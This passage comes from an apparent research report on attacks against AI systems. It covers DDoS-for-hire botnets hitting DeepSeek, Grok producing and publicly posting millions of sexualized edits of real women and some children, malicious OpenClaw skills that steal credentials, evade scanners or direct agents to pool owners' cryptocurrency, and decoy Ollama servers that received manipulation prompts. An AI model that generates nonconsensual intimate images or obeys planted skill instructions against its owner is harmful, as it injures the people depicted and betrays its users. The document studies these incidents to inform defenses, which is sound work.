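An XLab expert took the botnets' arrival to mean that "professional attackers have entered." The suppliers are professionals, but their customers need no technical skill and not much money. On the day of the search, an investigator sat beside Foltz as customers promised payments of $800 and then $1,000. Most customers could attack for no more than 60 seconds at a time, although the highest-paying ones got longer. According to an estimate in the complaint, a large 30-second attack might cost a victim between $500 and $10,000.

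Allodi and colleagues describe an economics in which an attack has to repay the fixed cost of developing it. Hiring changes this, because Foltz and Slaykings paid that cost once and spread it over all their customers. RapperBot carried out more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims between April and early August 2025, or roughly 2,900 a day. CyberInsider puts the number of paying clients at about a dozen, which means about 240 attacks per client per day. A customer launching that many attacks could have added a newly famous AI company for almost nothing. The size of the attack on DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that the attacker was rich or even cared much about DeepSeek.

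With so few clients, though, RapperBot was not available to everyone willing to pay for an attack. If the client list was similar in January, the customer was probably already in the business of attacking websites. There may also have been no customer. XLab inferred the hiring from how the botnets normally operated, and according to the plea agreement, Foltz also used RapperBot for his own benefit.

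We may never find out, because Foltz wiped the botnet's logs about once a week and the surviving attack data begin in April 2025. *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, the announcement from the US Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska, does not name DeepSeek. The link between RapperBot and DeepSeek comes from Chinese security companies, not all of which are independent sources. Antiy credits XLab for it, and NSFOCUS's later account repeats XLab's count of 16 control servers. However, 360 also reported a sudden increase in botnet commands on January 30, based on its own monitoring.

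According to the investigation, Foltz and Slaykings kept RapperBot at a moderate size to avoid detection and would not let customers attack KrebsOnSecurity. In their private messages, Slaykings explained that attacking Krebs meant "a lot of problems for zero money." Yet their botnet attacked X, which was far more famous. They seem to have worried less about a target's fame than about whether its owner would track them down.

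## Grok's image editing, December 2025 to March 2026: publicity and weak safeguards

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X (formerly Twitter). Grok has a public account on X, so anyone can tag it under a post and its answer appears in the same thread. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users alter any picture on the site by typing the change they wanted. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), X did not notify the person whose picture was altered. Within days, enormous numbers of users were asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and Grok was posting the results in public.

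Attackers in the earlier cases needed a trick or a tool, such as the repeat command for Tay, jailbreak prompts, or botnets for DeepSeek. Grok's users could simply ask for what they wanted, and *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that they did not need to get around any safeguard. The case shows what can happen when guardianship is very weak, and it raises doubts about whether attackers are a distinct kind of person.

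### From rollout to restrictions

Sources disagree about when the button appeared. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, says Musk announced it on December 24. PetaPixel reproduces a post by Musk dated December 25, and The Independent gives December 29. Time zones might explain the difference between the first two dates, but not the third. Sources also disagree about whether the first restrictions came on January 8 or January 9.

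| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 20–22 | More users succeed in getting revealing images from Grok |
| December 24–29 | X introduces the edit button |
| December 28–31 | Requests to undress women and girls take off |
| December 31 | Musk posts two images made with Grok |
| January 3 | Musk threatens users who make illegal content |
| January 8 or 9 | X limits image-making through Grok's account to paying subscribers |
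| January 14 | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |

The trend began before the button was introduced. Harrison Dupré cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day for the first row of the table, and AI Forensics says requests to undress people escalated throughout December. Copyleaks, a company that detects manipulated media, told Tom's Guide (*Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*) that the trend seemed to begin with adult performers who used Grok to edit their own photos for marketing. Other people then started making similar edits to photos of women who had not agreed to it.

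### Fourteen times as many images

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8.

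This is better evidence than the DeepSeek timeline that attention raises volume, because it uses the same method for both periods. But it counts every image Grok posted, including harmless ones, and leaves out requests Grok refused. If Grok refused many requests before December 31 and few afterwards, part of the increase came from Grok refusing less often rather than more people asking.

There is some reason to suspect that Grok's safeguards were weakened in late December. Fortune (2026) wrote that the problem grew rapidly then, when Grok "apparently began granting" many requests to alter other people's pictures. According to Digital Camera World, Grok had started refusing such requests after an earlier report about them. Indicator, a publication about online deception, cites a CNN report that the wave of abuse followed a meeting in which Musk expressed frustration with the limits on Grok's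 image-making. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's own account saying "we've identified lapses in safeguards," but text that a chatbot generates about itself is poor evidence of what its engineers did.

The button's newness may also explain part of the surge. The nine-day period that preceded Musk's posts began on December 22, so it includes Christmas and at least two days when the button did not yet exist, or a full week if The Independent's date is right. The button was at most about a week old when the surge came. Nobody knows whether the same posts would have had the same effect if the feature had been available for a year.

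Musk's posts may have encouraged people to make these images, both by showing a vast audience that Grok could do it and by suggesting that the owner of the site found it funny. Someone who saw the bikini picture could reasonably have concluded that X would not punish them for making a similar one. The posts raised publicity and probably lowered the perceived risk of punishment on the same day, so the image counts cannot separate the two effects.

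The counts also don't measure attack intensity. X's head of product said that a surge of traffic over four days in early January had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. But X already had hundreds of millions of users, so its audience cannot have grown anything like fourteenfold, and the number of images per X user must have risen steeply. The number per person who used Grok to make images might have stayed the same while far more people tried the feature, and no source gives the number of such people for both periods.

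### Whether the sexualized share rose

Sexualized images should have become a larger share of Grok's output if Musk's posts attracted people who wanted to undress others, but stayed at about the same share if the posts attracted all sorts of users equally. Three groups estimated the share during the surge: AI Forensics (Bouchaud, 2026, *Grok Unleashed*), The New York Times (Conger and colleagues), and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit whose estimate was the highest. All three used AI models to sort the images.

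| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |

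The estimates in the last column don't reliably show whether the share rose or fell in the new year. One later estimate is lower than Bouchaud's and the other is higher, but the two are based on different criteria. Conger and colleagues left out men and deliberately kept their estimate conservative. The Center included men and children, and it counted some images of people who were fully dressed but in a sexual position.

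Of Bouchaud's images with people in minimal attire, 81 percent showed women, so women in minimal attire appeared in about 43 percent of all the images. The Times found that at least 41 percent of images were sexualized images of women. The two figures show no sign of a large change, but "minimal attire" and "sexualized" are different tests, and the Times figure is a minimum.

The dates are a bigger problem, because none of the estimates covers only the period before Musk's posts. Bouchaud's comes closest, but it includes December 31 and January 1. If Grok produced images at a steady rate within each of the Times's nine-day periods, those two days account for about four-fifths of its images in Bouchaud's eight days. A sample drawn in proportion to output would therefore mostly reflect the surge. Splitting Bouchaud's sample at December 31 would give a better answer, but the published report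 does not do this.

In a fourth estimate, Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) also reports that Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. These figures imply about 190,000 images of all kinds in a day, far fewer than the Times's daily average of 490,000. Oh may have chosen a quiet day or seen only part of Grok's output.

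The number of sexualized images almost certainly rose, whether or not their share of all images did. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualized, the Times's minimum of 1.8 million sexualized images for the next nine days would be nearly six times as many. For comparison, Oh found that the other five leading sites for such images averaged 79 new ones an hour.

The Center identified 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, or 0.5 percent. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's calculation, which scales this up to 23,338 images out of an estimated 4.6 million. Bouchaud found 30 images of young people in minimal attire in a sample of the same size, but used a different definition and checked the images by hand, so the two counts do not show that such images became three times as common.

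### Two million conversations after the restrictions

The most careful measurements date from after the surge. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27, 2026. X had refused the team official access to its data, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's page of replies at random times and collected the most recent conversations, usually about 20 per visit. This produced a roughly random sample of 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the team could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those.

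An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had apparently asked Grok for an intimate image of a real person and received one. A member of the team reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the image conversations. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those gives 2.94 percent, the better estimate of images made without consent, though the researchers could not verify anyone's identity or ask the people pictured whether they had consented.

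About 86 percent of the confirmed conversations targeted one person, and 81 percent of the people targeted appeared to be women. The named targets included the singer Billie Eilish and the actor Sydney Sweeney (28 conversations each), Donald Trump (20) and Musk. Fontana and colleagues classed 23 percent of targets as private individuals. This figure is unreliable because the AI model they used to assign public roles was correct only 52 percent of the time in a test. They think it is more likely to be too low than too high.

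This 3 percent and the Center's 65 percent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the restrictions removed nearly all the abuse. The Center counted images that looked sexual, regardless of who had asked for them or whether the person shown had agreed, so a performer's edit of her own photo could count. Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which the user explicitly requested an intimate image of a real person and got one. Their test would have produced a figure below 65 percent for the January images, but nobody knows how far below. The users had also changed, since by February only subscribers could make images through Grok's account. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, and they say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell.

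The study is more useful for its count of users, which the January estimates mostly lack. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, or 4.2 percent of the 19,998 who asked Grok for an image. They averaged about 1.8 cases each, and multiplying that by their share of users gives 0.08 cases per image user. This is close to the attack intensity defined earlier, but it counts only successful attempts that the sample caught, so the true number per user over the five weeks must be higher.

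### Guardians and payment

X had little capacity to supervise Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. European Union law requires X to report each year on the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item."

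The people in the photographs had the strongest reason to act as guardians, but X gave them no effective way to do so. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg (in a report republished by The Star) that two strangers had used Grok to undress her in a picture taken at a bar. She and her friends reported the images and got no reply. When she reported another post by one of the strangers, X replied that the post had broken no rules. A costume performer said that blocking Grok's account had not protected her pictures.

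On January 3, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. TechSpot reports that X said these could include permanent suspension and referral to the police. Oh's count of 6,700 images an hour came two days later. Without a similar count from January 2, we can't say that the threat had no effect, but it did not stop the abuse. We would expect this from Nagin's research on deterrence, since users could see thousands of others doing the same thing in public and keeping their accounts.

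Governments pressured the company instead of the users. India gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing, French prosecutors opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access. X introduced its restrictions during the same two weeks, so this pressure probably contributed to them. However, Fontana and colleagues cite research finding that a new American law did not suppress activity on three deepfake forums. The European Commission's investigation of X was still undecided in December 2026.

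Lawfare contrasts X's response with Google's after Gemini produced absurd images of Black and Asian Nazis. Google switched off image generation until it had fixed the problem. Microsoft likewise took Tay offline within a day. X left Grok's image editing free to use for more than a week after the surge began, then charged for it.

The charge changed who could take part. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22 percent of the images before the charge and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78 percent, even with nobody frightened or persuaded into stopping. Conger and colleagues report that the number did fall significantly.

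Payment might also deter people, because it ties an account to a card and a name. According to DW, xAI presented the limit as a way to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. But subscribers will see a higher chance of getting caught only if they expect somebody to check. Charging for access also gives X a financial interest in the people it is supposed to restrain. Mobile phone networks had a similar conflict of interest when they profited from stolen handsets.

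The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half around New Year to less than 10 percent by January 13 and 14, according to AI Forensics. This comparison is more trustworthy than comparing 65 percent with 3 percent, because the same organization made both measurements. The payment requirement alone could explain the drop only if subscribers had requested such images far less often than everyone else from the start. New filters are a more likely cause, and the fad may also have been fading, so the drop is weak evidence about sanctions.

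Some of the abuse may also have moved to Grok's separate app and website, which the restrictions did not cover. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that people could still make images there without a subscription. AI Forensics found much more explicit content there than anything Grok posted on X. Nobody outside the company can count the images people make in private, so the fall on X overstates the total fall by an unknown amount.

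### Whether these users were attackers

Arguably, people who used Grok this way were not attacking it. The software did what they asked, its owner had joined in, and X told at least one victim that it saw no violation. If an attack means using a system against its maker's rules, those rules were unclear in the first days of January. X claimed to have "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity but did not enforce this through its software or its moderators.

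The definition of an attack also covers using a system to harm people, whether or not the company allows it. Someone who had Grok undress a stranger in a reply to her own photograph attacked her, even if xAI had no objection. A performer who edited her own picture did not attack anyone, and neither did Musk when he put himself in a bikini. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a user who put a friend in a bikini as a joke that the friend may or may not have enjoyed. None of the January estimates of sexualized images tried to separate these cases, so they are not counts of attacks.

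Many of the people involved were probably not habitual offenders. Nobody has surveyed them, so this is an inference from how many images they made and how little effort it took. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 different users. Only 30 percent of the requesters' profile pictures showed a face, and only 27 percent of their usernames included a first name, but in each of these groups about 83 percent appeared to be men. Men make up a large part of X's audience, so this would not help anyone identify an offender in advance.

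Rational choice theory explains why so many people might take part. Before Grok, as Fontana and colleagues describe, someone who wanted a fake intimate image had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. Each step took effort and gave the person a chance to reconsider. People without the skill had to depend on others. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined 16,876 requests for such images on a 4chan board and found that only 22.6 percent received a matching response from a volunteer. Grok reduced these steps to one public message. When effort and risk are both close to zero, even someone who expects only a moment's amusement has enough reason to act.

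Routine activity theory explains this fairly well because it doesn't assume that offenders are unusual. But it treats the supply of motivated offenders as given, and here the feature and its publicity seem to have increased it. Someone who would never have searched for an undressing website could see other users' results in a thread and copy them.

In Fontana and colleagues' data, 80 percent of the people who obtained intimate images appeared only once, but the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. The share of one-time users is close to that in Shen and colleagues' study, where 79 percent of accounts shared a single jailbreak. Some of the apparent one-time users presumably made other requests that the sample missed. All of these people also acted after X introduced its restrictions, which may have discouraged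 casual users more than determined ones, so repeat users could have accounted for a smaller share of the cases in January.

Not all committed abusers welcomed the newcomers. Indicator quotes a member of a group on the messaging app Telegram where people traded advice on making sexual deepfakes. The member complained that "too many people" were using Grok openly under women's posts and would ruin it for everyone, and wanted the activity kept to private groups. Some of the Discord jailbreakers in 2023 had kept their prompts private for the same reason. In January 2026 too many people were using Grok this way for it to go unnoticed, and X restricted the feature within days.

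## OpenClaw, November 2025 to mid-2026: an agent attacked once it became popular

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers or rented servers. It connects to a language model such as Anthropic's Claude, takes requests through messaging apps, and carries them out by reading email, editing files or running programs. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it for free on November 24, 2025, and renamed it several times. It was called Clawdbot for most of January 2026, then Moltbot for three days, and OpenClaw from January 30.

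Users can extend the agent with add-ons called skills from a public registry, ClawHub. Each skill is a folder of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with code. Anyone can submit one, including people who want to steal from the users who install it.

The case separates novelty from publicity better than DeepSeek does, because OpenClaw spent about two months in near obscurity before it became famous.

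### What made it a suitable target

OpenClaw had three of Cohen and Felson's four properties by mid-January at the latest, namely value, low inertia and easy access. It lacked the fourth, visibility, until the end of that month.

OpenClaw's value to a thief depended on what its owner had connected to it. Snyk (2026), a security company, explains that an add-on has all the powers of the agent that installs it, so it can read files and stored passwords and send messages in the owner's name. Inertia was low because ClawHub did not review the add-ons people submitted. A publisher needed only a text file and a week-old account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

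By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so strangers cannot contact most copies directly. Some owners opened their copies to the internet to use them from anywhere, and researchers can count those copies by scanning for them. But owners who kept their copies closed could still download a malicious add-on from the registry, so counts of "exposed" installations leave out many of the people at risk from add-ons.

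### From about 1,000 installations to over 21,000

According to *Agents Unleashed*, the wider technology world noticed the project after a post on the forum Hacker News in late January. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reports that more than 85,000 GitHub users had starred it by January 29, nearly all within about a week.

*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the scanning company Censys, reports that exposed installations rose from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* uses scans by another company, Bitsight, which found almost 1,000 installations between January 1 and 27. The table lists these figures alongside attacks on add-on users. Most of the information about the attacks comes from OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) and from Koi (2026),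 a security company that audited the whole registry.

| Date | Reach | Malicious add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | First release | None known |
| January 1–26, 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 exposed installations seen | None known |
| January 27–29 | Google searches for "clawdbot" peak; exposed installations rise 177 percent in a day | First one appears on January 27; 28 by January 29 |
| January 31–February 2 | 21,639 exposed installations on January 31 | Total reaches about 386 |
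| February 16 | More than 10,700 add-ons on ClawHub | 824 |
| April 20 | 66,157 add-ons on ClawHub | 627 |
| May 17 | | Two more, in the style of the January ones |

Early news stories gave a lower figure for the first wave. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports 14 add-ons for January 27 to 29, which was OpenSourceMalware's count before it updated its article to say 28. OpenSourceMalware describes the 386 add-ons as a separate second wave, but its breakdown by account includes add-ons from the first, so 386 is probably the total for both waves.

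Counts for early February conflict even more. Koi found 341 malicious add-ons among the 2,857 on ClawHub. Snyk scanned 3,984 add-ons as of February 5 and confirmed that 76 were malicious. By that day, the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Snyk's figure is low partly because it includes only add-ons its staff had checked by hand. Its *Technical Report* (2026) says they did not have time to check everything the scanner had flagged. Attackers also republished the same add-on under new names. One account uploaded 28 copies of a tool for installing updates, which could reasonably count as 28 attacks or as one.

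### The quiet weeks as a test

The first known malicious add-on appeared 64 days after OpenClaw's release, on the day searches for the agent peaked. If newness were enough to attract attackers, some should have arrived in November or December. ClawHub was receiving a few dozen submissions a day by mid-January, so criminals could have used it nearly two weeks earlier than they are known to have.

Researchers only started looking for attacks in late January, which might explain why nobody reported earlier ones. But Koi examined every add-on then on the registry, so it would have caught older malicious ones that were still there. Koi did not publish upload dates, so a few of the 341 malicious add-ons it found could be from before January 27.

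The 386 malicious add-ons are weak evidence that fame raised the number of attacks per installation as well as the total, because a single account, hightower6eu, uploaded 354 of them. All 386 together come to about 18 for every 1,000 exposed installations at the end of January. At that rate, the quiet weeks, with about 1,000 installations, should have produced about 18 malicious add-ons, but they produced none. Without that account, the rate is about 1.5 per 1,000, and finding none in the quiet weeks would be unremarkable.

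The same small numbers weaken the evidence against novelty as a cause of attacks. Only seven accounts were behind the 386 add-ons, or about one account for every 3,000 exposed installations. Even if a new agent attracted three times as many attackers per user, we would expect only one attacker during the quiet weeks. So OpenClaw's early history shows that being new did not bring it a noticeable number of attacks, but it can't show that novelty has no effect on the number of attackers per user. These calculations also assume that exposed installations were a constant fraction of all installations, which nobody has checked.

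The malicious share of the registry gives a more reliable trend, because Koi did its count twice. That share fell from 12 percent at the start of February to 8 percent on February 16, even though the number of malicious add-ons more than doubled, because honest authors were arriving even faster than malicious uploads. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), which used a different detection method, put the share at about 1 percent by April 20. More than half of the 627 malicious add-ons it confirmed were the same 354 from hightower6eu. These percentages measure the risk of picking a malicious add-on at random. Attacks per user can't be calculated because nobody has published the number of people using ClawHub at each date.

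Later exposure figures are even harder to use. CyberDesserts (2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 live installations on March 31, and says that exposure had fallen sharply since a peak in February. Yet 63,070 is almost three times what Censys found in January. The February peak probably comes from other scanners with looser criteria. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) repeats a figure of 135,000 from one such scanner.

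### A few thieves with many add-ons

The attackers on ClawHub seem to have been few, possibly a single group, whereas Tay and Grok attracted crowds. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious add-ons it found to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. OpenSourceMalware found that the add-ons it examined relied on the same server, and that one account's add-ons downloaded files from another account's GitHub page. In the April data, 88 percent of the malicious add-ons came from two publishers. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind these accounts.

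They wanted money, and their malware searched for cryptocurrency wallets, keys to accounts on cryptocurrency exchanges, passwords saved in browsers, and credentials for other computers. Of the add-ons Koi found, 111 were disguised as cryptocurrency tools and 34 as aids for betting on the prediction market Polymarket. Another 57 were presented as tools for summarizing or downloading YouTube videos, which suggests that the thieves preferred rich victims but were also willing to steal from ordinary people.

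These attackers didn't need to understand OpenClaw very well. Their add-ons mostly told the user to install another program, which was ordinary password-stealing malware. Koi identified the Mac version as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, though OpenSourceMalware thought it was probably a strain of NovaStealer instead. If Koi is right, the fixed cost of the attack was small. Suppose it was $1,000. With 1,000 reachable copies of OpenClaw, the attack is profitable if each copy is worth more than a dollar to the attacker on average. With 21,000, each needs to be worth only more than about five cents. A thief who already rents the malware to rob other people would spend even less to add OpenClaw users as targets.

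This reasoning explains the timing without assuming that fame itself attracted the thieves. The number of potential victims and press coverage rose in the same week, so we can't tell whether the thieves came because they had read about OpenClaw or because it had enough users to make theft worthwhile. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* blames the attacks on sudden popularity and the confusion over names, which made fakes easier to pass off as the real thing.

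Other criminals exploited only the project's name. According to HackingPassion, a personal blog, when Steinberger gave up the project's old account names on January 27, scammers seized them in about ten seconds and used them to promote a worthless "CLAWD" cryptocurrency, whose total value briefly reached $16 million. Tom's Hardware also mentions a fake OpenClaw extension for a popular code editor, from a few days before its report on the malicious add-ons. Like the makers of the counterfeit DeepSeek websites, these criminals were drawn by the publicity.

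### Exposed, probed or compromised

The most alarming account of direct attacks is *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026). Cheek, a researcher at the security company Flare, wrote that exploitation began within 72 hours of widespread adoption, and that several organized groups were stealing keys, intercepting messages and spreading malware. The article puts the number of exposed installations at more than 30,000 but doesn't give a number of victims. VPN Central's *Hacking Groups Target OpenClaw AI Framework in Mass Attacks* then described these as "over 30,000 compromised setups," which Cheek's article doesn't support.

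An exposed installation is one that a stranger can contact over the internet. Censys found that most of the exposed installations still required a token, which works like a password. Cheek also counted 312,000 machines with OpenClaw's usual port (a numbered channel for connections) open to the internet, but an open port does not prove that OpenClaw is running. Cruz checked whether it was and found just over 30,000 installations on that port between January 27 and February 8.

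There is good evidence that people tried to break into OpenClaw installations. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) describes a decoy that imitated one and received its first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried to manipulate the AI with written instructions. More sophisticated ones had evidently studied OpenClaw's code, because they ignored the AI and tried commands that matched it. Interest continued into the spring, when a scanner began looking for OpenClaw by name, according to *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026). However, a decoy cannot show how many real owners lost anything.

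Download counts don't show how many people were compromised either. Hightower6eu's add-ons had almost 7,000 downloads in total, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that attackers inflated their download counts to look popular. A person who downloaded an add-on also had to follow its instructions before the malware could run. Snyk, which had a commercial incentive to emphasize the threat, wrote that it did not assume every malicious add-on led to a successful compromise.

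*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes how an attacker published a malicious version of Axios, a software component, and a security firm found evidence that the code had run on affected computers. Many other programs use Axios, so OpenClaw may not have been the intended target. The public evidence makes it more likely that criminals were trying several ways to profit from OpenClaw's new users than that they had hijacked tens of thousands of agents. But password theft is easy to miss, and victims may never have connected a later loss to an add-on.

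### Scanning arrives and attackers adapt

Almost no one was guarding against malicious add-ons when the attacks began. Many of the malicious commands could be read in the first paragraph of an add-on's description, and OpenSourceMalware's researchers found one within minutes. They contacted ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times before Steinberger answered. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) says the developers acknowledged that they could not review so many submissions in time.

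Removing add-ons did little to deter attackers. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one with 7,743 downloads that disappeared from ClawHub on February 3. Later that day, a Snyk engineer found that the attacker was back. Attackers can easily replace a lost account, since all they need is a week-old GitHub account.

The software itself became somewhat safer. Fogel and Cohen report that until late January it did not require a password from visitors by default. The first version under the OpenClaw name removed the option of running without a password or token, although Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a." Chen and colleagues describe more security fixes on March 9.

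ClawHub also began to scan add-ons. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, says the February reports prompted ClawHub to bring in VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, and a scanner called ClawScan. On June 1, ClawHub announced a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA for additional screening.

Scanning caught only some attacks. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious add-ons in three registries, including ClawHub, that already had security checks. Scanners' results also rarely match. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) published the results of three scanners for 67,453 add-ons. Of the add-ons that at least one scanner flagged as malicious, more than 80 percent were flagged by only one, and 0.69 percent were flagged by all three.

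By July 15, only 23 of the 627 malicious add-ons from April were still identifiable on ClawHub, and the registry had labeled all 23 malicious or suspicious. This is an improvement for users, but it is weaker evidence that attackers had lost interest, because it measures how thoroughly ClawHub removed known add-ons, not how many new ones people tried to upload.

Some attackers adapted. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious add-ons that ClawHub's checks had not blocked. Two, published on May 17, repeated the January method with a new server and new malware. A third used the original server but was disguised in a way that defeated the scanners. The remaining two were frauds that contained no conventional malware, so a scanner that looks for password theft would have nothing to detect. One gave financial advice that always steered users toward links that earned its publisher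 a commission. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to drive up the price of a token that the publisher had bought cheaply.

Attackers also became more patient. In data Chen and colleagues collected up to mid-March, most risky add-ons were risky from their first release, and the few that started out harmless typically changed within about an hour. In August, Zenity (2026) reported finding dozens of malicious add-ons in public registries. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes how some of their publishers uploaded harmless copies of real add-ons to skills.sh, a rival registry, and waited for downloads to accumulate before altering them. One family of these add-ons reached 1.7 million downloads, though Zenity stresses that this is not the number of victims. Tighter checks on ClawHub may have pushed some thieves toward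 skills.sh, but nobody has shown that the same people were involved.

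## Criminals after access and profit: decoy servers, stolen accounts and forums

Tay, DeepSeek, Grok and OpenClaw were all new or famous when people attacked them. Strangers also try to get into the many AI systems that are neither, such as models that companies and hobbyists run on their own servers without telling anyone.

### Servers that nobody announced

Researchers study this traffic with decoy servers, fake systems that exist only to record who contacts them. A decoy has no customers, so its visitors are either looking for such a machine or scanning the whole internet. Researchers also know how many reachable copies they put online, so they can measure attack intensity, a figure that was missing for DeepSeek and Grok.

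Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, report on four decoys that the Technical University of Denmark ran for 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own machine. By default, Ollama does not ask for a password. Two decoys ran on a cloud hosting company's network in Frankfurt and two on a university network. In each place, one decoy gave fixed replies and the other could adapt its replies, for example by doing simple sums. The team never advertised the decoys, but they received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

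| Decoy | Requests | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, fixed replies | 156,169 | 1,859 |
| Cloud, adaptive replies | 67,119 | 799 |
| University, fixed replies | 47,134 | 561 |
| University, adaptive replies | 20,465 | 244 |
| Average | 72,722 | 866 |

The average was 866 requests a day, but the busiest decoy received nearly eight times as much traffic as the quietest. A few addresses account for much of that difference. The median address sent two requests to a fixed-reply decoy or three to an adaptive one, but one address sent 63,690 to a single fixed-reply decoy. The university's fixed-reply decoy received fewer requests than that in total, so the address must have contacted the one in the cloud. It sent 41 percent of that decoy's traffic and 22 percent of the traffic in the whole study. Without it, the average would fall to 676 requests a day.

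The two cloud decoys each received requests from about 1,400 addresses, but one recorded more than twice as many requests as the other. Elzer and colleagues associate the fixed-reply decoys with long runs of automated retries. A few programs probably reacted differently to one server's answers, so its higher total is not good evidence that attackers found it twice as attractive.

Many of the requests were also not clearly attacks. About 79 percent were only queries for the server's list of models or its software version, which legitimate researchers and search engines also request. The other 60,000 or so were attempts to use a model or change the server's collection of models. Counting only those gives 179 requests per decoy per day, about a fifth of the headline rate, and some of those may also have come from researchers.

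Elzer and colleagues mention a similar project, HIVE-AI, which recorded 16,682 requests at one site in 20 days, or about 834 a day. That is very close to the Danish average, but the Danish decoys varied widely, which suggests that the match is partly luck.

An individual server therefore needs no launch or publicity to attract strangers. A server running an unknown product might attract less attention, though, because Ollama itself is well known. Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, lists nearly 20,000 exposed copies of it. The visitors' programs were evidently written to look for Ollama, since they requested its list of models 102,795 times and the server's front page only 3,429 times. Anyone who writes such a program can use it on all of those copies, which fits the economic argument that attackers prefer targets with many copies to new ones with few.

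Some visitors had plainly criminal aims and tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency or to alter a model so that it would ask its users for bitcoin. Only 19 prompts asked for dangerous or otherwise prohibited material, such as instructions for making drugs, so few of these visitors resembled the jailbreakers who attack chatbots. Far more prompts were trivial questions whose answers a program can check, such as seven times eight. Another 172 requests told the model to pretend to be a specific, more capable model. A reseller might do this to pass off a free model as an expensive one, though the requests don't prove it.

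### Researchers and professionals

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88 percent, over eleven days starting December 28. Monthly attack totals would therefore show a large increase that winter, even though there may have been only one new attacker.

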